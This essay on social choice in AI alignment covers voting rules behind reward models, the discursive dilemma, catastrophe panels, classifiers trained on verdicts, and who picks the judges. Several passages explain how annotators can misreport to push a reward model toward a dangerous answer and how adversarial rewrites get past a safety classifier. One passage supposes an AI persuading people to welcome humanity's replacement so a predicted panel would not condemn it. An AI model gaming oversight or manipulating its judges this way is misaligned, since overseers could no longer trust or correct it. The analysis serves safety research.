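Companies already combine many people's judgements when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the company trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), one of the critical questions this method raises is how annotators' expressed judgements relate to their actual preferences. The standard method treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion, so it cannot recognise an annotator who is deliberately trying to sway the result.

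How much such an annotator can achieve depends on which voting rule the training amounts to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the usual method ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Ranking this way favours answers that few people strongly object to, which sounds suitable for avoiding catastrophes, but people can manipulate it by placing a strong rival to their favourite below answers they like less.

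Suppose three of five annotators prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. An answer gets one point each time an annotator prefers it to another answer, so A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If B's two supporters each give one false answer, claiming to prefer C to A, A falls to 6 and B wins with 7. If A's three supporters also falsely claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B. C then finishes ahead of B, even though everyone likes C least and two people like B best. If C is dangerous and B is harmless, a reward model trained on these scores learns to score the dangerous answer higher.

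Many companies first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the two supporters of B then gain nothing by lying about C, because A still beats both B and C by three to two. Misreporting can still work under Copeland's rule in other cases.

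Training can also turn a small distortion in the reward model into a large one in the finished system. In the idealised case, the language model's probability of giving answer y becomes proportional to

π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)),

where π_base(y) is its probability before this training, r(y) is the reward, and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. If β is 10, annotators who shift the difference in reward between two answers by 0.5 change the relative odds of those answers by a factor of about 148.

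### Predicting verdicts instead of collecting them

If a model predicts most of the verdicts, judges cast fewer votes in which they could lie. Whether this eliminates misreporting depends on what the model learns from.

If the model learns from verdicts the judges have given, they can still lie in those verdicts. Each lie may also have more effect, because the model extends it to outcomes the judge never saw. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 200 outcomes and the model predicts her verdicts on 100,000 others. Each verdict she gives then influences 500 predictions on average. She might falsely condemn a mild form of surveillance so that the model predicts she would condemn everything similar. The sincerity proof no longer applies, because the classification of one outcome now depends on her verdicts about others, which violates independence.

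A designer could instead train the model on things people wrote or did for other reasons. This works only until people learn that their public statements will count as verdicts. A political movement can then organise its members to express horror at whatever it wants counted as a catastrophe. Letting each judge inspect and correct the predictions about her would catch some errors, but she can also make false corrections.

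The people who build the model gain a new way to bias the result. By adjusting it to clear outcomes slightly more often, they can change the predicted verdicts of the whole panel at once, and they could easily do this by accident. Bribing 34 judges is harder, and any of them could reveal it. Checking the predictions against fresh verdicts from real judges would reveal a large bias, but only on outcomes that people can judge, and only if those judges are sincere.

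The AI may also influence what people would say. If its goal is to avoid whatever the panel would condemn, it can change either the outcome or the judges. If it persuaded people to welcome the replacement of humanity, even a perfect predictor of their verdicts would correctly predict that they would not condemn it. A designer could prevent this by asking what the judges would have said on a fixed date before the AI started, since later persuasion could not change that answer. But the standard would then also ignore everything people learned after that date, including any good reason to change their minds.

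## Getting a consistent standard from verdicts on separate criteria and cases

A panel can judge perhaps a few hundred outcomes, but an AI choosing between plans may have to classify millions. Somebody has to extend the panel's verdicts to outcomes that no judge has seen. The panel could vote on separate criteria, such as whether a loss is vast and whether it is irreversible, and a written rule could combine the answers. Or engineers could train a model on the verdicts to classify the remaining outcomes. Either method can produce a standard that contradicts the judges' own verdicts.

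### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges agree that an outcome is a catastrophe if and only if the loss is both vast and irreversible. They consider a future in which everyone lives in a pleasant simulation.

| | Is the loss vast? | Is it irreversible? | Is it a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

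Judge 2 thinks people could leave the simulation if they tired of it. Judge 3 thinks they could never leave but would lose little by staying. Each judge applies the rule correctly, yet the majority answers contradict it, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

Conitzer and colleagues give a parallel example about AI training. Everyone agrees that a system should give an output if and only if the output is safe and helpful. One evaluator finds an output safe but unhelpful, another finds it helpful but unsafe, and a third finds it both safe and helpful. Two of the three call the output safe and two call it helpful, but two also think the system should not give it. A company that followed the majority on safety and helpfulness separately would release this output, while one that followed the majority on whether to release it would hold it back.

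A common remedy, they note, is to consider only consistent sets of answers and pick the one closest to what people reported. If the closest set is the one that overrules the fewest individual answers, this does not settle the three judges' case. Adopting any one judge's answers overrules two answers from each of the others, so the three sets tie, and they disagree about the simulation, which one judge condemns and the other two clear. Exact ties should be rarer on a large panel.

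The gap between criteria and conclusions can grow with the number of criteria. If at least t of n judges accept each of r criteria, the number who accept all of them may be as low as

rt − (r − 1)n,

or zero if this is negative. With two criteria and 67 votes out of 100 for each, at least 34 judges must condemn the outcome. With five criteria and 80 votes for each, the rule can condemn an outcome that every single judge clears.

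### Which thresholds avoid contradictions

Dietrich and List worked out when threshold rules stay consistent. Their result depends on sets of statements that contradict one another but would stop doing so if any one statement were dropped. "The loss is vast", "it is irreversible" and "it is not a catastrophe" form such a set, given the rule. Let z be the size of the largest such set among the questions the panel answers. If accepting any statement or its negation takes m votes out of n, the panel's answers are certain to be consistent if and only if

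m > n − n/z.

Here z is 3, so each answer needs more than two thirds of the votes, or at least 67 on a panel of 100. A consistent judge can accept at most two of the three statements, so 100 consistent judges give at most 200 acceptances. The panel therefore can't accept all three statements, because that would take at least 201.

Rules with more criteria need larger majorities. When a rule joins its criteria with "and", z is one more than the number of criteria, so four criteria need 81 votes out of 100 and nine need 91. If the judges also vote on the rule itself, even the two-criterion example needs 76.

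Higher thresholds achieve this consistency by leaving questions open. Suppose 34 of 100 judges answer like Judge 1, 33 like Judge 2 and 33 like Judge 3. If every answer needs 67 votes, the panel finds the loss vast and irreversible. But only 34 judges call the simulation a catastrophe and 66 say it isn't one, so the panel doesn't decide whether it is a catastrophe, even though its other two answers imply that it is. Dietrich and List prove that, when z is greater than 2 and all statements share one threshold, only unanimity guarantees that the panel accepts everything its answers imply. In the running example, the judges are not unanimous about any of the six outcomes.

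If the AI treats undecided outcomes as permitted, it may pursue the simulation after the panel has found the loss vast and irreversible.

A designer could try setting a different threshold for each statement. Let a, b and c be the votes needed to accept "vast", "irreversible" and "catastrophe". For the panel to answer every question exactly once, rejecting these statements must take n + 1 − a, n + 1 − b and n + 1 − c votes. Dietrich and List's conditions for consistency then reduce to

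a + b ≥ n + c, c ≥ a and c ≥ b.

Since c is at least a, the first condition forces b to equal n, and by the same reasoning a equals n. All three thresholds must therefore be n, so condemning requires unanimity. For a rule that joins its criteria with "or", the same calculation gives the single veto. Neither rule gave the panel of 100 a usable standard.

When a definition mixes "and" with "or", as in "vast and irreversible, or cruel", a panel of two or more that votes on each part and on the conclusion cannot be sure of giving complete and consistent answers, whatever threshold it sets for each vote. California's SB 53 has this mixed form, because it requires one of two levels of harm and also one of several kinds of conduct by the model.

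### Voting on criteria or on conclusions

The panel can avoid contradictions by voting on some questions and deriving the answers to the rest, but the choice of questions can decide the result. In Dietrich and List's example, a three-member government considers whether another country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether to accept the principle that action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. If the government votes first on the weapons and the principle, it finds that there are no weapons and derives that it should not act. If it votes first on acting and the principle, it decides to act and derives that the weapons exist.

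The simulation panel could make the same mistake. If it first votes that the loss is vast and that the simulation is not a catastrophe, it must conclude that people could leave, even though two of the three judges believe people could not. An AI that planned around this answer would be treating a verdict as evidence about how the simulation works. A panel should therefore never use its verdicts on conclusions to settle questions of fact.

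Voting on criteria can also be more accurate. Suppose eleven judges are each right 80% of the time about each criterion, all their errors are independent, and the rule is correct. The table shows how often the panel misses a real catastrophe and how often it calls a vast but reversible outcome a catastrophe.

| What the eleven judges vote on | Catastrophes missed | Vast but reversible outcomes condemned |
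|---|---|---|
| Each criterion, by simple majority | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| The conclusion, by simple majority | 17% | 0.4% |
| The conclusion, with 5 votes needed to condemn | 5.8% | 2.1% |

Direct voting does badly because a judge usually has to get both criteria right to recognise a catastrophe, and she does so 64% of the time. Voting on each criterion separately lets the panel combine Judge 2's correct answer on one criterion with Judge 3's correct answer on the other.

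This advantage disappears if the rule is wrong. A brutal dictatorship that is certain to collapse after 500 years is reversible, so it doesn't count as a catastrophe under the criteria, but judges asked directly might well say it is one. Voting on criteria also gives judges a new reason to misreport their views. Judge 2 doesn't want the simulation to count as a catastrophe, and she can get that result by falsely denying that the loss is vast.

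Criteria are still easier to apply to new cases, because people can check facts such as whether an exit exists without asking the panel again. A sensible designer would use criteria for most outcomes and ask judges for direct verdicts on a sample. Where the two disagree, the designer would have to find out whether the judges misjudged a fact or the rule left something out.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

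Unanimous verdicts can hide disagreement about the reasons for them. Mongin (2015) calls this "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge. *Philippe Mongin*, a later appraisal of his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

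The same thing can happen when a panel judges a risky plan. Suppose an AI proposes to build artificial minds that will either replace humanity or serve it forever, and nobody is sure which. Two judges, Ruth and Omar, both value doing nothing at 0.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the minds replace humanity | 90% | 10% |
| Value of replacement | +10 | −20 |
| Value of permanent servitude | −20 | +10 |
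| Expected value of the plan | +7 | +7 |

Ruth and Omar both clear the plan, so it passes even the single-veto rule. But Ruth should clear it only if the probability of replacement is above two thirds, and Omar only if it is below one third. If the probability is between one third and two thirds, both should condemn the plan. No single probability would lead both to clear it, so they agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the facts.

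Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, such cases exist whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of consequences in opposite orders. He considers a narrower principle, under which unanimity counts only if people agree about both the probabilities and the values, but he finds problems with that too.

Mongin's counterexample is an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so she expects the number of white balls drawn to be odd. If both report this, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is two and both reports are wrong. Similarly, a plan might have two safety systems, and two judges on a panel might each discover that a different one is broken. Each would clear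 the plan because she assumes the other system works. They would discover the danger only by sharing what they know. The two people in the urn example also correct themselves once they hear each other's reports.

A designer can prevent disagreements like Ruth and Omar's by asking for verdicts on fully described outcomes rather than on plans. Ruth would then condemn permanent servitude and Omar would condemn replacement, and under the single veto the AI could pursue neither. Somebody would have to estimate the probabilities of the outcomes separately. Asking about outcomes doesn't prevent every case of spurious unanimity, which Mongin argues can arise even without uncertainty.

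His objection seems too broad for verdicts that condemn. A believer and an atheist may condemn human extinction for different reasons, but it would be odd to dismiss their agreement because of that. Their reasons do not depend on contradictory predictions, and sharing evidence would probably not lead either of them to stop condemning extinction. Ruth and Omar, by contrast, would stop agreeing if they shared an estimate of the risk.

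### Training a classifier on the verdicts

Somebody still has to apply criteria like "vast", and much of what alarms people may not fit any short list. Machine-learning engineers usually avoid written rules by having several people label each example and training a model to predict the label for new cases. They must choose how to turn each example's labels into something the model can learn from, and the method they choose is a voting rule.

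*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that majority labels, the usual choice, override minorities before training even begins. Keeping every label separate doesn't help if the model makes only one prediction per example, because it can reduce its errors most by matching the largest group. Majority labels can also make a model look better than it is. On one comment-moderation task, a classifier scored a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time when judged against majority labels, but only 73% of the time once researchers took account of labels from outside the majority.

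A cautious designer might instead label an example catastrophic if any rater objects. This applies the single veto to the training data, so false alarms become more common as more people label each example. A classifier can avoid learning many random mistakes, because nothing in the examples predicts them. But it can learn a rater's consistent convictions, so this rule could turn one rater's unusual view into a prohibition on every similar outcome.

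### The injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used physical injury in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe. A language model was given three sentences from a story and wrote one more. A separate classifier was meant to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. If it let such a sentence through, that counted as a "catastrophic failure".

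Contractors labelled each example as injurious, not injurious or "Unsure", and the researchers trained the classifier to treat "Unsure" as injurious. The hardest test examples were ones that contractors had rewritten to fool the classifier. Two other contractors checked each rewrite and a third broke any tie, so two votes out of three decided whether it was injurious, and no single rater had a veto. The project's caution came from counting "Unsure" as injurious and from setting a very low cutoff for the classifier's score, about 0.2%.

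With that cutoff, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples in ordinary test data. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the language model could write another sentence. An AI could tolerate false alarms in the same way if it had many acceptable plans, but not in an emergency with only two options.

The classifier did much less well against people trying to fool it. The researchers repeatedly collected examples that got past it and trained it on them. This raised the time contractors needed to find a new failure, using a tool that suggested word changes, from 13 minutes to only 26. An AI searching for permitted plans could find gaps in a catastrophe classifier far faster, even if it wasn't looking for them. Injury is also an easier concept than catastrophe, and the researchers chose it partly so that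 non-experts could recognise failures.

### Modelling each judge separately

In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would label a comment. The user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their labels and only then combines the predictions into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

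The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times the share implicit in a large existing dataset, and the juries' verdicts changed 14% of the classifications. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' verdicts was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

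The main advantage of modelling each judge on a catastrophe panel is that a designer could change the threshold without collecting new verdicts. The system would predict 100 separate verdicts on a new outcome, and the designer could apply k = 34 or k = 51 to them. Using the single veto this way would be risky, because one wrongly predicted veto would condemn the outcome. Modelling each judge also does not remove the discursive dilemma. Even if the system predicted the three judges' views of the simulation perfectly, the designer would still have to choose whether to combine their verdicts on the criteria or their conclusions.

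Conitzer and colleagues suggest extending this approach to language models. Developers would train a model to predict a person's ratings from their characteristics, then use it to simulate the ratings of a representative population. An explicit voting rule would combine the simulated ratings, either during training or each time the language model answers. They also suggest treating ethical principles as the voters. Developers would train a separate model for each principle to rate answers by that principle, then combine the ratings, which is a form of voting on criteria.

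### What later work found about learned standards

These 2022 projects used models that are small by current standards. Much of the research since then concerns the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe how a reward model trained by standard methods can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers, which no sensible voting rule would do.

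This happens because one set of parameters has to fit every comparison. In the simplest models, each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, so changing a weight to fit one comparison also changes the scores in many others. Training optimizes the overall fit, so the resulting model may contradict a unanimous verdict on one comparison in order to fit a larger number of others better. Researchers first proved this for these simple models and later extended the result to more complex ones.

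The theorem concerns comparisons rather than yes-or-no verdicts, but a catastrophe classifier also has to fit many cases with shared parameters, so it could permit an outcome that all 100 judges condemned. A designer should leave some unanimous verdicts out when fitting the classifier, then test it on them. The designer should also store the panel's verdicts so that the classifier never overrides them. For outcomes the judges haven't seen, the designer must rely on the test.

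Near-duplicates cause another problem, which Halpern and colleagues explain: adding slightly reworded copies of an answer to the training data can change the scores of unrelated answers. If an AI writes the outcomes that judges compare, it may produce fifty versions of the pleasant simulation and only one of a dictatorship. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so that near-identical answers get near-identical scores and extra copies barely affect the other answers' scores.

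Somebody must then decide which outcomes count as nearly identical. Two descriptions of the simulation might differ only in whether people can leave, and Judge 2's verdict depends on that. A measure of similarity based mainly on wording would push the two descriptions' scores together, and the classifier could fail to distinguish a reversible outcome from a permanent one.

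## Who sits on the panel and who chooses them

After settling the threshold and the method for extending verdicts, a designer still has to choose the judges. On a close question, that choice can matter as much as the threshold, and it gives whoever makes it a kind of power that no rule for counting verdicts limits.

### How far a selector can shift the result

Suppose 48% of a population would condemn some outcome, and a simple majority decides. A panel of 100 that mirrors the population contains 48 judges who condemn it, so the outcome is permitted. A selector who knows everyone's views can reverse the verdict by replacing three of the judges who clear it with three who condemn it. Lowering the threshold from 51 to 48 would have the same effect for this outcome, but outsiders are less likely to notice the swap because the published rule stays the same.

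A selector who knows only how groups differ can do nearly as well. Suppose half the population lives in towns, where 30% condemn the outcome, and half lives in the country, where 66% do. A panel of 500 random people from each half has about an 8% chance of condemning it. With 600 country people and 400 townspeople, the chance is 85%. The selector could defend the extra country seats as a way to hear from people whom city institutions neglect.

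A selector can also get the verdict they want by drawing panels repeatedly. A single random panel of 100 has a 31% chance of including at least 51 people who condemn the outcome. If the selector can discard a panel and draw again, the chance of getting at least one such panel rises to 67% in three draws and 99.7% in sixteen, even though each panel is random. A single panel of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of condemning the outcome. Larger panels therefore protect against luck, but not against a selector who gives one group extra seats.

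Under the single veto, adding one judge who condemns an outcome forbids it, however many others clear it. To permit an outcome, a selector has to remove every judge who condemns it. In the running example, the selector would have to remove two judges to let the AI do nothing, and 30 to permit the end of organised religion. Under unanimity to condemn, adding one judge who clears an outcome permits it, and the selector would have to leave out all four judges who clear human extinction to make it count as a catastrophe.

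Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that a selector can bias the result with a defensible rule. A designer could reasonably count everyone now alive, or only people who meet some moral standard, and could weight them equally or by how strongly they feel. Someone who knows which option would produce the result they want can adopt it and give the respectable reason for it. Jury learning offers a partial check. It includes a search for the smallest change to the panel that would reverse a verdict, and a designer could publish the result of that search for every close question. However, a dishonest selector could use the same search to find which seats to change.

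### Who decides who decides

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, divides the design of any such system into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He argues that designers have to make all three before the process starts and can't "let the AI figure it out".

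Before a vote can settle who belongs on the panel, someone must decide who may take part in that vote, and voting on that question would require choosing yet another group of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Real democracies have avoided it only by starting with an existing group. For example, Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

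Requiring that a panel would vote for itself is a poor way to stop the regress, because a panel that excludes people can pass when an inclusive one fails. Yudkowsky describes a case in which 80% of humanity would like to disenfranchise the other 20%. A panel of everybody would vote to shrink to the 80%, and the panel of the 80% would then endorse itself. A dictator who thinks that only he should decide would also pass.

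Another possibility is to count everyone the decision affects. This fits the intuition that people should have a say in what happens to them, which is one of Baum's main reasons for consulting society. But the decision may determine who exists. Baum's example is posthumans, people whom technology has greatly enhanced. Humans may prefer to stay as they are, while posthumans would presumably want to come into existence, so whether they exist could depend on whether the designer counts them in advance. The AI successors raise the same problem. Of the 100 human judges, 62 condemn being replaced, so the successors may never exist unless they are counted and outvote those judges.

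Baum concludes that designers who consult society still have to make ethical choices, and he thinks this strengthens the case for giving an AI a chosen ethical view directly. He is right that the choices remain, but his case for choosing a view directly doesn't follow so easily. By his own account, a designer who picks an ethical view alone gives standing to one person. That is also an answer to the boundary problem, and most of the people it excludes would find it harder to accept than a broad panel.

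### Children, future people, animals and copied minds

About a quarter of the people alive when Baum wrote were under 15. He thinks leaving them out may not matter much if their parents are included, because parents care a great deal about their children's future. Future generations are less protected, because many people care less about distant events. They could vastly outnumber everyone alive, since the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, and they would suffer most from a permanent dictatorship. Nobody can consult them, so they would need proxies, and someone would have to choose the proxies too.

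Animals would need proxies too. Baum imagines robots that run factory farms and learn their values only from people. They could continue the present cruelty, or make it worse if managers' callousness replaces farmhands' sympathy. A human panel might accept a future in which factory farming continues forever, while an animal's proxy would presumably condemn it. But the proxy would be guessing, because researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain but must make sweeping assumptions to infer a verdict from the results.

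AI systems pose a different difficulty because anyone with enough computers can copy them, so if they count as judges, they could outvote every human. If AI judges who all clear the AI successors join the panel of 100, then under simple majority 24 copies are enough to permit the replacement of humanity, because the panel splits 62 to 62 and there is no majority against it. If clearing requires two thirds of the votes, 86 copies are enough. Under the single veto, the judges who already object would still block the replacement however many copies joined, but any one copy could also forbid anything else.

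Baum is reluctant to exclude AI systems just because they would outvote humans. He compares such an exclusion to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. He also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who would avoid the problem by never building machines that deserve a say. A designer could instead count identical copies as one judge, so that nobody could gain votes by copying a file. The designer would then have to decide how different two copies must become before they count separately, and an owner could make small changes to each copy to pass that test. Baum adds in a later paper that an attacker who found a way to alter one mass-produced mind could alter thousands of judges at once.

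### Why Yudkowsky counts every living human

In his original proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky argues that the AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He asks what advice he would give to programmers from al-Qaeda if they were competent, cautious and afraid of ruining the future. He couldn't persuade them to count only people like him, so the best advice they might accept is to count everyone. They would give him the same advice for the same reason. The argument works only on people who admit that they might be wrong, which Yudkowsky assumes about his imaginary terrorists.

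Arbital explains why the group should stop at living humans, and it gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals.

1. People may be mistaken in thinking that animals should have a vote. If humans would care about animals after enough reflection, a process based on humans will protect them anyway.
2. Animals' wishes, if an AI extrapolated them, might be very strange and might include ruling over other animals that suffer.
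3. People disagree about animals, and it is fair to ask those who care most to spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

The page concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify counting only the project's contributors, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Animals don't sponsor the project, can't block it, and won't be angry if somebody takes over the world without consulting them. The same is true of unknown intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe and of dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard, whom the living could still decide to include later.

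On this view, "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Small children and uncontacted tribes can't protest either, but Arbital gives four reasons to include them. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might object, including them keeps the boundary simple, and ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead. Animals will live in that future too, so the boundary seems to rest more on simplicity and politics than on any moral difference.

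The third reason is also weaker for a panel than for CEV. Arbital assumes a system where people can concentrate their influence on what matters most to them. A judge who gives yes-or-no verdicts has one vote on each outcome and can't save votes for the outcomes that affect animals. Under simple majority, 40 judges who cared passionately about animals would lose to 60 who barely cared. The 40 would win if clearing an outcome took two thirds of the votes. A designer who leaves animals off the panel therefore has an extra reason to choose a low threshold for condemning.

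A commenter on the Arbital page denies that equal votes for living humans is a strong Schelling point, because someone could also argue for counting every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, weighting people by their present influence, counting all humans who have ever lived, or counting the people who would have been born. The commenter also questions whether equal votes would prevent conflict, since almost every researcher, investor and regulator would have far less influence than they have now. If the aim is cooperation, it would be more natural to give each party enough influence that none gains by defecting. A dictator who wanted to be fair could redistribute everything equally or leave everything as it is, and people could justifiably object to either.

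This objection is strong against the claim that equal votes will keep the peace, but weaker as a guide to who should judge catastrophes, because a panel weighted by power would give the most votes to those best able to protect themselves. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for starting from a chosen subset of humans, but it grants that people who couldn't communicate would naturally settle on all humankind. It also accepts that a larger group reduces the danger from any one psychopath. That is true when the process blends many minds into one result or follows the majority, but if any one member can veto the result, a larger group increases the danger.

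Counting only the living also rewards past and future killing. Baum points out that genocide left Indigenous peoples with a much smaller share of today's population than they would have had, and that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other groups do. He also imagines two countries, one that builds an AI to follow the values of all living humans and one that invests in weapons. The second could kill everyone in the first, and the AI would then follow the killers' values. A designer could remove this incentive by fixing the list of eligible people as of a past date, but this would leave out everyone born later.

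### Two checks on the result

Arbital gives the people who contributed to the project a separate check. The AI first works out what everyone on Earth would want. It then works out what the contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and they approve or reject the first result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI tries the fallback version that filters out disregard for others' welfare. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

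The contributors can't amend either version. The AI also removes any thought of theirs that the fallback might suit them better, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. They still have more power than a yes-or-no vote would give them, because they choose among three endings (everyone's version, the fallback and a shutdown). That choice carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no vote. How their votes are weighted also matters, because a project's funders might have most of them. Arbital offers several ways to measure contribution without choosing one.

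The Last Judge, who reviews the predicted result before the AI starts, has less power, because this person can only say whether to proceed or stop. The role is limited in this way because anyone who sees the result will be tempted to change it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who had built such an AI. They might look at its plans, be appalled that nobody in the future died gloriously in combat, and overrule it. But a fault in the design might destroy them if they refused to look. The page therefore suggests that the programmers should learn nothing beyond the judge's "stop", and adds that the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

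A judge who can veto outcomes one at a time can steer the AI by rejecting everything except her favourite, whereas the Last Judge can reject only the whole package. Yudkowsky says of programmers that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." For a catastrophe panel, this means a final reviewer should see the complete permitted set and accept or reject it once. The decision may still be agonising. Yudkowsky imagines a future that lets infants follow their own wishes away from ordinary human development. The Last Judge would see both the weeping parents and wise philosophical arguments in favour, and Yudkowsky admits that he would get some such questions wrong.

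Someone who can use an off switch repeatedly can steer the outcome by rejecting designs until one suits them. Yudkowsky would allow programmers at least three tries at a design, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence, but he would be extremely reluctant to let them look through sixteen. The figures for redrawing a panel support his caution, since a selector who gets sixteen draws is almost guaranteed the desired majority. He also says that stopping before the final launch leaves humanity no worse off than before, but this is true only if the default outcome is tolerable and nobody else launches something worse in the meantime.

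### Which version of a judge counts

The designer must also decide whether to count what a judge says now, what she would say if she knew the facts, or what she would say after much longer reflection. Yudkowsky illustrates the second option with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Similarly, a judge might clear a plan because she wrongly believes a safety system works. Most people would agree that the designer should count the verdict she would give if she knew it didn't.

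In the third possibility, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and a better Fred would be horrified at the decision. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a conclusion to the present person. At a short distance Fred would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping their friends should stay within a short distance, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere, but he would let an AI go further.

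His reason is a question about the Last Judge: "should the past have a veto over the future?" If a panel's present verdicts bound the AI forever, the panel would have that veto. Like the panel from 1800, it might block changes that later people would regard as progress. Extrapolated judges could avoid this, but nobody alive could check whether the AI had extrapolated them correctly.

Baum doubts that idealised judges would judge better. Moral philosophers have reflected more than most people, and some have reached conclusions that would be catastrophic to act on. His example is David Benatar, who argues that having children is always wrong, which would mean that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want extinction before he developed his theory. A panel of such judges would not count human extinction as a catastrophe. The designer would also have to choose between judges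 who reflect alone and judges who reflect together. Yudkowsky expects people to become nicer in each other's company, while Baum points to groupthink and to the great moral philosophy written largely in solitude.

Even for present views, the result depends on how they are measured. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI would conclude that she prefers speed if it watched her drive, but that she prefers saving energy if it gave her a questionnaire. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which annual rates ran from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that people value later events more than present ones, and an infinite rate means that they don't value later events at all. Depending on the method, the same judge could count a disaster 200 years away as a catastrophe or give it no weight.

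Extrapolation is easiest to defend when it needs little precision. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition if it extrapolated them perfectly. That would be precise enough for a threshold of 51% or 67%, but not for one of 80%. A cautious designer could rely on real judges who have had the facts and time to think, and use extrapolated verdicts only as warnings that those judges should reconsider an outcome. Repeating the vote every few years would limit how long past voters' veto lasts.

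### Lotteries, volunteers and paid raters

A designer who accepts that every living human should count has to draw a sample, because no panel can seat eight billion people. Citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who study a public question and advise on it, usually begin with a lottery. Many invited people decline, and those who accept differ from those who don't, so organisers set quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education.

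Quotas make the panel look more like the population but give volunteers unequal chances of serving. Suppose 40% of a population are graduates, but 700 of 1,000 volunteers are. Filling a panel of 100 with 40 graduates and 60 others gives each graduate a 5.7% chance of a seat and each of the others a 20% chance. With several quotas, the differences can be extreme. If the panel needs two farmers and only two volunteer, both are certain to serve. Organisers can choose the lottery that keeps the chances as equal as the quotas allow, but any lottery that meets the farmer quota must seat both of them. If one member's veto were enough to block a decision, a movement that wanted to block everything could look for a hard-to-fill quota and supply a volunteer who fits it.

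Quotas also can't correct for traits that nobody measures, including willingness to serve. Suppose 1% of the population regards any use of powerful AI as a catastrophe, and these people are five times as likely as others to volunteer. They would make up 4.8% of the volunteers. A panel of 100 drawn from the volunteers would include at least five people with this view about half the time, compared with 0.3% of the time for a panel drawn from the whole population. A rule that requires five vetoes would therefore protect harmless outcomes much less than it appears to. Organisers could reduce this problem by paying enough that most people they invite accept.

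Whoever sets the quotas also helps choose the panel. Quotas for town and country would have prevented the extra country seats in the earlier example, but an organiser who wanted those seats could leave residence out of the quotas. A reasonable safeguard is to publish the quotas before anyone knows the questions and to hold the draw in public, with no redraws.

Few existing AI systems give a panel real authority. In 2024, Baum found that systems designed to follow society's combined values were uncommon and mostly served research. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, an early commercial system, learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, with no quotas or vote, and they quickly taught it to be obscene. Microsoft still decided whose influence counted, and according to Baum it was then left trying to work out how to give a more suitable mix of people a say.

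Researchers who collect judgements on AI safety choose their raters more carefully, but they also make the final decisions themselves. Rastogi and colleagues used their raters' disagreements over AI-generated images to compare groups, and the verdicts weren't binding on anyone. Redwood Research let contractors decide the labels for its injury classifier, but the researchers set the cutoff for what the system rejected. In jury learning, whoever runs the system specifies the jury, and the raters whose verdicts it predicts have no say in which juries they appear on.
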